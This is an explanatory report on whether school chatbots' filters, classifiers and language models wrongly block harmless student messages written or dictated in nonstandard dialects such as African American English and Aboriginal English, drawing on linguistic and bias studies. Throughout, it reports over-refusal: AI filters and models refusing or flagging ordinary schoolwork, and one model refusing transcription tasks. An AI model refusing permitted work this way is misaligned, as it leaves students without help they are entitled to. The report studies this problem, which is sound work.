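# Unequal Refusal Rates for Students Who Speak Nonstandard Dialects

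## How school chatbots block messages and whose English is at issue

School chatbots answer students' questions about schoolwork in ordinary conversation. Each is built on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Schools and their suppliers add filters against abuse, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the model can also decline to answer. All of these safeguards sometimes stop harmless messages. The evidence is mixed on whether they do so more often for some students because of the English those students write.

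The usual point of comparison is Standard English, the variety that schools teach and use in textbooks and exams. A nonstandard dialect differs from Standard English and has its own rules. The term "nonstandard" describes the dialect's status and does not imply that it is defective.

A Year 9 student solving a pair of simultaneous equations might type, "Is elimination the easiest method here?" Elimination means adding or subtracting the equations so that one of the unknowns drops out. *False positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that when a developer sent this sentence to OpenAI's moderation model, a free tool for detecting harmful content, the model flagged it for self-harm and violence. One report cannot establish how often this happens, and the same sentence may pass today because OpenAI plans continuous upgrades to the model. The sentence is in Standard English, so wrong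 flags can affect students whatever dialect they use, but it remains unclear whether some students get more of them than others.

### From the keyboard to the answer

The education department of New South Wales, which runs the Australian state's public schools, has built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. The department tried it in 16 schools in the first term of 2024 and in 50 the next term, then opened it to all staff, according to the NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat* page. Students in Years 5 to 12 got access on October 14, 2025, the launch date reported in iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October*. Feedback on writing was among the top five student uses in the trial, according to the NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool*. A student who wants feedback pastes in whole paragraphs of their own prose, so the filters process far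 more of that student's English than they would with a short question.

The NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* lists three kinds of safeguard: profanity filters, "semantic analysis to detect harmful content", and topic restrictions. EducationHQ, an education news site, gave a longer list when it covered the launch: a system prompt that sets the chatbot's boundaries, a scan for "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk the chatbot out of its rules), a profanity filter on both messages and answers, a content filter on what the student submits, and an "orchestrator" that picks the model and knowledge source for each request. Neither account gives the order of the checks or their error rates, but chatbots of this kind typically start with the check that takes the least computation.

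A word-list filter compares the words in a message with a list of banned ones and stops the message if it finds a match. "Elimination" is unlikely to be on any such list, so an algebra question containing it goes through. A student who types "asses" for "assess" may be blocked, since the filter ignores the rest of the sentence. Mindjoy, a company that sells AI tools to schools, criticises most traditional filters for doing little more than blocking listed words or topics. Under the product safety standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which have applied to England in their current form since January 2026, filters should also catch common misspellings and abbreviations of prohibited content. A filter that treats near-misses as matches will catch more evasion, but probably also more innocent words from students whose spelling is unconventional.

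The moderation classifier comes next. It is a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. OpenAI's version returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, where a higher score means greater confidence. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The flag on the elimination question therefore stops the student only if the school's software acts on it. Khan Academy uses OpenAI's technology to flag conversations in Khanmigo, its tutoring chatbot, and tells students that the system can make mistakes. Word lists and classifiers are together called moderation filters. They check incoming messages or outgoing answers, and they are separate from the language model that writes the answers.

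Microsoft, whose Azure cloud hosts NSWEduChat according to iTnews, has a filter that rates text as safe, low, medium or high for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, whereas OpenAI uses decimal scores. By default, Microsoft's filter blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high. Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of text that is safe on the violence scale. Violence in literature or a game is rated low if the text does not glorify it, so a question about the murders in *Macbeth* should pass. Historical references to the Holocaust are rated medium even when they endorse nothing, so the default setting would block them in an ordinary history assignment. Customers can change these settings. The department's description of NSWEduChat's filters names neither a classifier nor a cut-off, so Microsoft's defaults are only an example of how such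 filters work, and New South Wales may use different settings.

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and the cut-off affects how common each is. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a filter wrongly flags. If it flags 5 of 1,000 harmless messages, the rate is 0.5%. Under-detection is the failure to flag harmful messages. A lower cut-off catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones, and a higher cut-off does the reverse. If a classifier gives slightly higher scores to harmless messages in one dialect than to the same messages in Standard English, most messages are unaffected because both scores are far below the cut-off. Near the cut-off, however, the small difference determines which students get an answer, so using the same cut-off for everyone produces a higher false positive rate for the dialect than for Standard English.

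If the filters let the elimination question through, the language model receives it along with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and the student normally does not see. A system prompt works only as far as the model follows it. If the instructions limit the model to schoolwork, for example, the model has to judge whether each message is about schoolwork, which is harder when the wording is unfamiliar.

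The language model itself may then decline to answer, which is called a model refusal. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training can also lead them to refuse harmless ones, just as a classifier can wrongly block them. NSWEduChat's orchestrator can send different requests to different models, and models differ in how readily they refuse, so a finding about one model may not apply to the next message the same student sends.

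Filters can also check the chatbot's answers. EducationHQ reports that NSWEduChat's profanity filter works in both directions, and Microsoft's defaults apply the harm classifier to answers as well as prompts. A useful reply about elimination will probably repeat the word "eliminate" several times, so a classifier checking the answer could make the same mistake as one checking the prompt. OpenAI warns that even a refusal may be flagged if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing.

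The last layer is an alert to staff. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* says that the content filter may pass self-harm concerns to the school. In *EdChat*, a similar tool from South Australia's Department for Education, notifications go to the principal by default. A maths question wrongly flagged as self-harm can therefore trigger an alert to staff.

Students often cannot tell which layer stopped a message, but Skill Struck's *FAQ* describes a case where the supplier could. The company runs each student message through OpenAI's moderation before passing it to Claude, Anthropic's language model. The moderation step can flag messages about horror, death or monsters, even though the same text passes when a teacher tests it directly in Claude. An experiment on Claude's refusals would have missed this problem. Skill Struck advises rewording the request and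 adding the educational context, which is probably easiest for students who are already comfortable with school English.

### Open, evasive and silent refusals

Over-refusal means blocking or declining a harmless request, whichever layer is responsible. In a hard refusal the chatbot openly declines, while in a soft refusal it evades the request, for example by asking for information the student has already given.

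Some chatbot replies are hard to classify. Journalists at *The Daily Telegraph* told NSWEduChat that they felt sad and lonely and asked it to be their friend. Kids News' *Generative AI chatbot to be rolled out across NSW public schools* reported that the chatbot "politely declined". The reply it printed offered sympathy, recommended talking to a parent, a teacher or another close adult, and offered help with school subjects, but did not include an explicit "no". Most readers would still take it as an open refusal because it makes the chatbot's purpose clear, but a researcher who counts only explicit statements of declining would have to classify it differently. Two studies can therefore report different refusal rates for the same replies.

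Soft refusals are especially hard to spot in a school chatbot because it is designed to withhold answers. NSWEduChat's student mode gives guidance and asks open-ended questions instead of just supplying answers. Daniel Margas, a Year 9 student who demonstrated the tool for reporters, warned users not to expect an answer within the first ten minutes. The chatbot is tutoring if a student asks about elimination and it asks what they notice about the coefficients of the two equations, but it is evading the question if it asks for equations the student has already typed out. Many replies fall between these cases, and readers can't classify them from a single transcript. Researchers therefore compare the chatbot's replies to paired prompts, which are two versions of one request that differ only in dialect or language.

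A silent refusal is a block or evasion that the student does not learn about or gets no reason for. It can come from any layer, and the technology seldom requires it. When Microsoft's filter stops a request, it sends the school's application an error that identifies the category of harm, and the application's designer decides what the student sees. Mindjoy says its platform immediately tells students why it cannot process a message. The Department for Education expects products in England to notify students of a block in real time and explain the reason in language suited to their age. The New South Wales page for families describes the filters but not what a student sees when one blocks a message. Without a reason, a student has little chance of telling a filter's mistake from a problem with the question.

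### The students concerned

Dialect speakers write wholly or partly in a nonstandard dialect that they may have spoken all their lives. The most important dialect in research on moderation is African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak. Its speakers can be fully fluent in English and still write the kinds of sentences that a filter's developers rarely used as examples of harmless text.

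Multilingual learners, who use another language at home and are still learning the language of the school, are in a different position. They may mix two languages in one message, translate an idiom word for word, or spell by ear. The NSW Department of Education clearly expects families like this among its users, since it publishes *Student access to NSWEduChat* in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and includes the number of a telephone interpreting service.

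Indigenous Englishes are varieties of English that developed in Indigenous communities, often influenced by the languages already spoken there. In Australia, many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak varieties known collectively as Aboriginal English. Some of its words look identical to Standard English words but have different meanings, which is one reason a filter can misclassify a message.

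One student may belong to all of these groups. A child might speak an Aboriginal language with grandparents and Aboriginal English with friends, and be learning Standard English in class. That child is a multilingual learner, a speaker of an Indigenous English, and a dialect speaker, because Aboriginal English is not the variety schools test students in. Studies that recruit or simulate one group at a time will tend to miss how the difficulties combine.

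Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The list omits Khmer and does not mention varieties of English. Microsoft says that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests. This does not show that the filter performs worse on a message in Aboriginal English or in a mixture of Khmer and English, but a school cannot rely on the published list to rule that out.

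The dialect gap is the rate at which a filter flags dialect messages minus the rate at which it flags matching Standard English messages, in percentage points. Researchers can estimate it directly with paired prompts. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" in some sentences, so a researcher might pair "Is elimination the easiest method here?" with "Elimination the easiest method here?" and do the same for thousands of other harmless questions. If a filter flags 1% of the dialect versions and 0.5% of the Standard English ones, the dialect gap is 0.5 percentage points.

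The gap can also be negative, meaning that the filter flags dialect messages less often. For harmless messages, this would favour the students who write in dialect. For messages that disclose self-harm, it would be under-detection, and a student in danger might get no response from the school. The same filter could in principle block a group's harmless questions and also miss its real distress.

### How small error rates accumulate

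Half a percentage point looks negligible for a single message, but students send many. Let *f* be the share of harmless messages that draw a wrong flag. One harmless message then passes with probability 1 − *f*. If flags are independent, so that a flag on one message makes a flag on the next neither more nor less likely, all of *n* messages pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of at least one wrong flag is whatever remains:

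1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Five messages a week over a school year of forty weeks make 200. The rates below are illustrations, not measurements of any product.

| Share of harmless messages flagged (*f*) | Expected wrong flags in 200 messages | Chance of at least one in 50 messages | Chance of at least one in 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 2 | 39% | 87% |

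The figure for *f* has to cover every layer that can stop a message. If four checks each stop a different 0.2% of harmless messages, together they stop 0.8%. The total is lower if they stop some of the same messages.

For the dialect gap above, the table gives a Standard English writer a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag in the year and a dialect speaker an 87% chance. This comparison becomes misleading for heavy users. After 1,000 messages both chances exceed 99%, although the dialect speaker can expect ten wrong flags and the other student five. The expected number, *n* times *f*, still shows the difference and, unlike the formula, does not assume independence.

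Treating flags as independent is a simplification, because real flags cluster by topic, as the examples of Skill Struck's monsters and Microsoft's treatment of the Holocaust suggest. A student writing a ghost story may have several messages blocked in one afternoon and none for the rest of the term. Flags also cluster because a student who resends a blocked message unchanged will usually have it blocked again.

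Flags also cluster by student, and an overall average can hide this. Suppose every student at two schools sends 200 harmless messages, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the messages at each school. At the first school, all students face the same rate, and about 63% of them get at least one wrong flag. At the second, all the wrong flags fall on a tenth of the students. Those students face a 5% rate, so they can expect ten wrong flags each and are almost certain to get at least one, while their classmates get none. Both schools would report the same overall false positive rate, even if the students in that tenth were exactly the ones who speak Aboriginal English.

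## Features of nonstandard English that a filter can mistake for harm

Linguists described several nonstandard dialects in detail long before schools adopted chatbots. Their work covers the grammar, spelling and word meanings that a filter has to process, so it helps predict, before anyone tests a product, which harmless messages a filter might mistake for harm.

### Dialect grammar follows rules

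A student who speaks AAE may write "She tired" where a classmate writes "She's tired". AAE speakers can drop "is" roughly wherever a Standard English speaker could shorten it to "'s", so "She tired" is correct AAE, even though it can look like a mistake. "I know how tired she" is incorrect in AAE for the same reason that "I know how tired she's" is incorrect in Standard English.

AAE also has a form that Standard English lacks, which linguists call habitual "be". Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, give the example "She be tired after school", meaning she is usually tired after school. A reader who takes "She tired" and "She be tired" as mistakes for "She is tired" will miss that the first describes how she feels now and the second how she feels most days. That difference could matter a great deal in a message about a student's mood.

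Speakers of Aboriginal English can leave out "be" too, as in "she wicked big", an example from the University of Western Australia's *10 ways Aboriginal Australians made English their own* (2021). Double negatives such as "No one got out of no motor" are also correct in the dialect, and speakers often ask questions without changing word order ("That's your Auntie?").

### Five routes to a wrong flag

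Unfamiliar grammar can raise a message's score because a classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If nearly all the harmless examples are in Standard English, and dialect forms appear mostly in online quarrels, the classifier may learn to treat the grammar itself as a weak sign of harm. How much real classifiers do this has to be measured, but even a weak effect could push a borderline message, such as a question about a battle, over the cut-off.

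Phonetic spelling can also mislead a filter. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) explains that Aboriginal English is mainly spoken and has no agreed spelling. Many speakers of AAE and Aboriginal English pronounce "ask" as "aks", so a student who spells by ear might type "Can I axe you something?", which a filter could mistake for a reference to a weapon.

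Words from traditional languages can also resemble English swear words. *It “bendy dis one”* (Oliver, Wigglesworth and Ober) describes a lesson in Western Australia in which a child called lumps on skin "kuntany", which means warts. The word begins with a common respelling of an English obscenity. A filter that searches inside words, or that catches misspelled profanity as England's product standards require, could block a student who typed "kuntany" in a science question.

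Some ordinary English words have a harmless local meaning and a violent or unpleasant standard one. The sample messages below are invented, but the meanings are documented.

| Word | Meaning in Aboriginal English | Harmless message | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadly | really good | "That volcano video was deadly" | death or danger |
| cruel | very | "I'm cruel tired after sport" | mistreatment |
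| shame | embarrassed | "I was shame to read it out" | serious distress |
| kill | hit or injure | "My cousin killed me with a ruler" | a killing or a threat |

The first three meanings come from the University of Western Australia. In *Indigenous Interpreting Issues for Courts*, Cooke (2002) warns lawyers that "kill" means "hit", "strike" or "injure" in many varieties of Aboriginal English. Mildren (1997) gives the same warning, and Cooke cites a history that traces the usage to the 1880s.

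A word list that contains "deadly" would block the volcano message every time. A classifier that weighs the whole sentence is much more likely to get it right, just as Microsoft's filter is meant to allow "You are the bomb!" The message about the ruler is harder to classify, because the student may be reporting a real blow. A teacher might want to know about it, but treating it as a death threat would be a mistake.

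A filter that always replaced the standard meaning with the local one would make other errors. Cooke analysed a police interview in which a man admitted having sex with a woman who was "asleep". His lawyer argued that he had meant "lying down", as "sleep" can mean in Aboriginal English. The interview did not support this, because the man had also offered "drunk" and "passed out" as equivalents. People who know both varieties use both senses, so a filter cannot tell what a word means from the writer's background alone.

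Finally, a filter can mistake in-group and reclaimed words for harm. Hutchinson and colleagues list "blackfella" as an ordinary Aboriginal English word for a Black person, and some Indigenous Australians deliberately write "Blak" for "Black". Some speakers of AAE use a form of a racial slur as a friendly term of address. Whether such a word is an insult depends on who is addressing whom, which a filter cannot reliably determine from the text alone.

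Word lists deal badly with words that are harmless in a dialect. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, combined two lists of words considered unsuitable for children and found "gay" and "queer" on both. To remove harmless entries, they dropped every word that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated suitable for all ages. This took "chicken" and "nuts" off the list, but it would not remove a word that is harmless in Aboriginal English and never appears in those films.

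### Aboriginal English, Kriol and traditional languages

The University of Western Australia estimates that about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, which is the only language of many children. It ranges from "light" varieties close to Standard English to "heavy" ones that outsiders often cannot understand. The heavy varieties are close to Kriol, which linguists classify as a separate language.

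Kriol grew out of a pidgin, a simplified language used between people who share no language. According to Cooke, survivors of eight language groups took refuge from massacres at the Roper River Mission in the Northern Territory in the early 1900s. Their children had not yet learned one another's languages, so they made the local English-based pidgin their main language, and as they used it, it became as complex as any other language. Kriol has four words where English has only "we", depending on how many people the speaker means and whether the listener is one of them. Oliver and colleagues put the number of speakers at more than 20,000, while the encyclopedia entry *Australian Kriol* lists 7,500 native speakers from the 2021 census.

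People spoke more than 250 traditional languages in Australia in 1788, but children still learn only about 12 of them as a first language. Words from these languages survive more widely in Aboriginal English. In a town in the south-west of Western Australia, Oliver and colleagues recorded two young children calling each other "winyarn", a Noongar word for sad, bad or weak. If an older student typed "I been winyarn all week", a classifier trained on Standard English might miss the possible sign of distress.

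Vocabulary also varies from place to place. Oliver and colleagues heard the tag "inni", meaning roughly "isn't it", only in the Pilbara and Goldfields regions, but they heard "unna", which means much the same, at most of the schools in their study. The Queensland Government's *Aboriginal English in the Courts*, a handbook for lawyers, reports noticeable differences between communities 100 kilometres apart. A supplier could add "deadly" to a list of exceptions fairly easily, but a list that served every community would need local advice and regular updates.

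The handbook also describes conversational customs that a word list can't capture. Speakers often seek information by hinting at what they want to know and leaving the other person room to respond. A student might write "I'm wondering about them simultaneous equations" and wait. A chatbot that treats only direct questions as requests could reply by asking what the student wants, which the student might reasonably take as evasion.

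Another custom is to answer "yes" to a question, particularly one from a person in authority, without necessarily agreeing with it or understanding it. Linguists call this gratuitous concurrence. If a chatbot responded to an unclear message by asking "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?", a "yes" might not mean that the student was. However, the handbook is about courtrooms, and students may not treat software as an authority.

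Comparable detail is harder to find for other Indigenous Englishes. Hutchinson and colleagues name Māori English in New Zealand among the varieties neglected in language technology, but do not describe its features. Many Native American and First Nations students in North America also speak local forms of English. The Australian examples cannot represent these forms, because their vocabulary comes from different languages and a different history.

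### How children change variety with audience and topic

A child who says "deadly" in the playground may not type it to a chatbot. The study by Oliver and colleagues is useful here because it recorded the same children at different times of the school day. The researchers recorded 230 Aboriginal students aged 6 to 11, along with 32 teachers, in seven schools in regional and remote Western Australia. Each child wore a recorder and a collar microphone for at least an hour of class, usually a literacy lesson, and then during recess or lunch. Aboriginal research assistants who knew Kriol and Aboriginal English helped check the transcripts.

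Aboriginal English was the main variety among the children at every school, though some children used mostly Standard English. Kriol was limited to the Kimberley region in the north. The children changed how they spoke depending on the listener and the subject. One of the youngest asked the class "Who popcorn!" about an abandoned packet, then immediately asked the teacher, "Miss, whose popcorn?" Another child told a friend "look what I bin foun'" and a few minutes later told the teacher "we foun'", without the Kriol past marker "bin".

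The change was often partial. During a science lesson, a child held up a bent drinking straw and said, "Miss, 'e bendy dis one, can I git a other one?" The request is clear and would be hard to mistake for harm, although it leaves out "is" and uses "a other" for "another".

Children who address a chatbot as they would a teacher will probably use fewer dialect features than they do with friends, which gives filters fewer chances to misread them. The dialect may come through more strongly if they treat the chatbot more like a friend, or write about a fight at lunch instead of fractions. The recordings don't show which happens, because they are of speech and didn't involve a chatbot. The children recorded also overlap only slightly with the students who use NSWEduChat, which starts at Year 5.

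### Why schools overlook some language learners

Aboriginal English and Kriol are contact languages, which developed where speakers of different languages had to communicate. Children who arrive at school speaking one may need to learn Standard English as a second language or dialect, but teachers often fail to notice. A child who speaks only Khmer obviously needs help, but a child who says "'e gat my name on" uses enough familiar words that a teacher may mistake the child's language for careless English.

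The Queensland handbook describes the same illusion among adults, who can talk across the two varieties without realising they have misunderstood each other. Many contact languages have no official name, so a family may have only "English" to write on an enrolment form.

*Invisible language learners*, a School News article by Carly Steele, Graeme Gower and Gillian Wigglesworth, shows how large the hidden difference can be. The researchers asked children at three primary schools in Far North Queensland to repeat 18 simple sentences in Standard English, such as "The dog barks at the cats", and marked the grammar. Children who spoke only Standard English averaged 71.1%. First Nations children from a rural town with a mixture of language backgrounds averaged 45.1%, and those from an Aboriginal community where most people spoke one contact language averaged 29.6%. All three groups had the same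 short-term memory capacity, so memory did not explain the gap.

The children's difficulties were uneven, which may make them harder to notice. The groups did equally well on "at", "in" and "on". The contact-language speakers had the most trouble with the "s" in "she runs", which a teacher could easily mistake for carelessness.

Hutchinson and colleagues point out that Aboriginal English has none of the standard codes that computer systems use to identify languages. A supplier that checks its filter separately for each home language on record would count many students who speak Aboriginal English as ordinary English speakers, and the average for that group would hide any errors specific to them.

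### When speech recognition supplies the word

Students can also dictate their questions. The filter then checks the transcript from the speech recognition software, including any mistakes, so it may block a student for a word the student never said.

Ramesh and colleagues showed that this kind of mistake is common in children's videos. They collected about 7,000 English-language videos from 24 YouTube channels for children and compared YouTube's automatic captions with transcripts from Amazon's speech recognition service. For nearly one video in ten, one of the two transcripts contained at least one of 16 highly inappropriate words. Two people listened to 100 clips in which such words supposedly occurred and heard none of them. The software had turned "crab" into "crap", "brave" into "rape" and "beach" into "bitch". Amazon's software often gave its wrong words high confidence scores, so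 discarding only low-confidence words would not have solved the problem.

The rate of one video in ten can't be applied to questions, because a video contains far more words than a typical question and background music caused some of the errors. Results also varied widely with the software. On the Sesame Street channel, Amazon's transcripts contained 122 of the inappropriate words and YouTube's contained two. The researchers noticed children and second-language speakers of English in many of the faulty clips but did not compare error rates between dialects.

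Ezema and colleagues cite an earlier study of five commercial speech recognition systems that found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Their own study used Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition model, on recordings of 34 adults tutoring American students in maths. Whisper was less accurate for the Black tutors, probably because of how they sounded rather than what they said. A second program, which rated the tutoring from Whisper's transcripts, was then less accurate for them too. Human transcripts showed the Black tutors using better teaching techniques than the white tutors, but this advantage disappeared when the program worked from Whisper's text.

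That program looked for good teaching, not harm, and the researchers grouped the tutors by race, not dialect. But a moderation filter would also work from the speech recognition's output and inherit its errors. Extra training on Black speakers' voices narrowed Whisper's accuracy gap but did not close it.

*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested three speech systems in the United Kingdom and found no significant overall difference in errors between monolingual and multilingual English speakers. Whisper and one other system did worse for Somali speakers, while the third was consistent across language groups. A school could therefore see a gap between language groups appear or disappear when its supplier changes the speech software, even if the filter stays the same.

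Current transcription software still makes errors that change the meaning of what was said, which matters for a filter. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a version of Whisper on clear recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with nonstandard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most errors replaced one word or phrase with another, and 88.5% of these substitutions changed the meaning.

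Transcription errors in the study included "gum" written as "gun", and "Gurmukhi", the script that Sikhs use for Punjabi, written as "good monkey". Dialect grammar was also transcribed wrongly, as when "I were like just messing about" became "I don't like just messing about". About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but sounded similar and made sense in context, so a student checking the text before sending it could easily miss them. The study included no Standard English speakers, so it does not measure how error rates differ between them and dialect speakers.

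Hutchinson and colleagues describe the design of a Google-funded project that works with Aboriginal partners to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English. They warn that speakers of minority dialects may blame themselves when the software fails. Speech recognition is likely to be even less accurate for other contact languages that are further from Standard English, such as Cameroon Pidgin English. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) tested Whisper on this pidgin. Its word error rate was 66.6% even in the best condition, and it replaced some local words with wrong ones. Some of the counted errors are due to spelling, since the pidgin's written forms differ from those Whisper produces.

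Students who switch languages within a recording face a related problem. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) used test recordings that included English, two varieties of Chinese and te reo Māori. Some versions of Whisper were poor at detecting and transcribing the parts not in English.

Whisper can also produce words when nobody is speaking. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), two phrases accounted for about 35% of this invented text, and the ten most common outputs for over half. Developers can remove such phrases automatically, but it is harder to correct "gum" transcribed as "gun", because students do sometimes say "gun".

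Some newer systems use a language model to process the sound directly, so the model can refuse at the transcription stage. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested speech recognition on recordings of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or slow. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, refused to transcribe 2.4% of the recordings when given no background information and roughly 24% when the prompt described the speaker's condition. The model treated the recorded words as instructions to itself and refused to carry them out. Short commands had the highest refusal rate, at 52%. The experiment shows that a spoken request can fail before a moderation filter has any text to check, though it did not cover dialects.

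### From a plausible route to a rate

The number of wrong flags a word causes depends on how often students use it in harmless messages and how often the filter flags those messages. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 harmless messages from a group of students use "deadly" as praise. If a classifier flags a tenth of them, the word adds 0.02 percentage points to the group's false positive rate, or one wrong flag in 5,000 harmless messages. A word list that flags every use of "deadly" would add 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, if each student sent 200 harmless messages, about a third of the students would be wrongly flagged at least once.

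Linguistic description can show that the word exists and what it means, but it does not provide either of these numbers. Oliver and colleagues did not count how often particular words or forms occurred, and children may not type the way they speak. The dialect gap also depends on how the filter treats the same message in Standard English. A filter that flags "That volcano video was deadly" might also flag "That volcano video was really good" because it mentions a volcano, and then the dialect would have made no difference.

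## Studies of toxicity classifiers on real posts

Much of the evidence on how often filters wrongly flag a nonstandard dialect comes from social media. Since 2019, researchers have compared how often toxicity classifiers flag posts in AAE and posts by other Americans. A toxicity classifier is a moderation filter that scores text for abuse, hate or rudeness. Developers built the classifiers in these studies for websites, not schools.

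Researchers collect real posts, estimate each post's dialect, run a classifier on them and compare the share it flags in each dialect. Real posts contain spellings and phrases that a researcher might not think to invent. But the AAE posts and the comparison posts come from different people and may be about different things, so the difference in rates is only a rough guide to the dialect gap. Measuring that gap requires messages that have the same content in each dialect.

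### Estimating a post's dialect

Twitter users rarely state their dialect, so most of these studies rely on a method that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with public tweets from 2013 that were tagged with a US location. To focus on ordinary conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links and tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

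The researchers then looked up the census area each tweet came from, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the percentages of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. For each user, they averaged these four percentages over all of the user's tweets. The averages describe the places a person tweets from and may not match the person's own race or ethnicity.

Next, a statistical model worked out which words go with which of the four categories. It assumes that each category uses words with its own frequencies and that a single tweet can mix categories. A program goes through every word in every tweet hundreds of times, reassigning it to a category each time. Apart from a small adjustment for rare words, the probability of choosing a given category is proportional to:

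*a* × (*b* + 10*p*) / (*n* + 10)

Here *a* is the word's share of all the words now in that category, *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *b* is how many of those are in the category, and *p* is the category's share of the user's neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood has as much weight as ten words, and the average tweet has only about nine. Even so, a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can get a low AAE probability if its words are more typical of other places.

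Later researchers usually apply the finished model to tweets without locations, so its estimate depends only on the words. Many count a tweet as AAE if the model gives a probability of at least 80%. The comparison group is "white-aligned" tweets, whose words are typical of white neighbourhoods. These tweets also depart from Standard English, so the studies mostly compare two kinds of informal English. A large dictionary lacked 58% of the most distinctive white-aligned words and 79% of the most distinctive AAE words.

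Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against what linguists knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely in the model's AAE category as outside it, and "iont" for "I don't" was about 930 times as likely. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the AAE tweets as in the white-aligned ones. But the model processes words one at a time, so it cannot detect the missing "is" in "She tired".

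The method is less reliable on other kinds of text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of AAE to check web pages that the model had classified as AAE. The speakers found AAE features in 45% of the pages that the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and names of musicians. The model probably does better on tweets, which it was designed for.

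Blodgett and colleagues also found an error that could occur before any toxicity check. A popular language identification program classified 13.2% of the AAE tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Nearly all the tweets they inspected from those classified as not English were in English. A school system that identified a message's language before choosing a filter could make the same mistake. Combining the program with the dialect model raised the share of AAE tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5% in a later sample.

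### What the 2019 studies found

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, worked mainly with two sets of tweets that paid online workers had labelled for abuse. One, the keyword dataset, contains about 25,000 tweets that its creators found by searching for terms from a hate speech list. The other, the mixed dataset, contains about 100,000 tweets and consists of a random sample plus extra tweets that were likely to be abusive. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back.

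The classifier trained on the keyword dataset labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the mixed dataset labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the non-abusive white-aligned tweets. The second comparison is more reliable because the first may rest on only a few dozen AAE tweets. A later team that split the keyword dataset in the same way counted only 49 inoffensive AAE tweets in the test portion.

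The difference was smaller when Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by the race their authors reported in a survey. The keyword classifier gave tweets by Black authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. When they grouped a different collection by estimated dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. A smaller difference by race is expected because many Black Americans write AAE only some of the time or not at all.

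They also tested Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw that many websites have used. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday," which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier, which counts words and short phrases, on each of five datasets. They then ran each classifier on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table gives one label for each dataset.

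| Training data | Label | AAE users' tweets | White-aligned users' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Mixed dataset | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Harassment dataset, labelled by its creators | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Racism and sexism dataset, labelled by its creators | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Racism and sexism dataset, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

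The AAE users had the higher rate in nine of the 11 comparisons across all the labels, and one comparison showed no clear difference. The white-aligned users had the higher rate only for the label "racism" in one dataset, where the classifier gave it to 0.3% of their tweets and 0.1% of the AAE users' tweets.

### Whether the posts differ in content

These differences could arise without any error if the AAE tweets contained more abuse. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, but they did not test this. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups use certain words at different rates. For example, the reclaimed form of a racial slur appeared in 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the other group's. The dialect model may even use such words to identify AAE, which would make it more likely to place tweets containing words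 that classifiers penalise in the AAE group.

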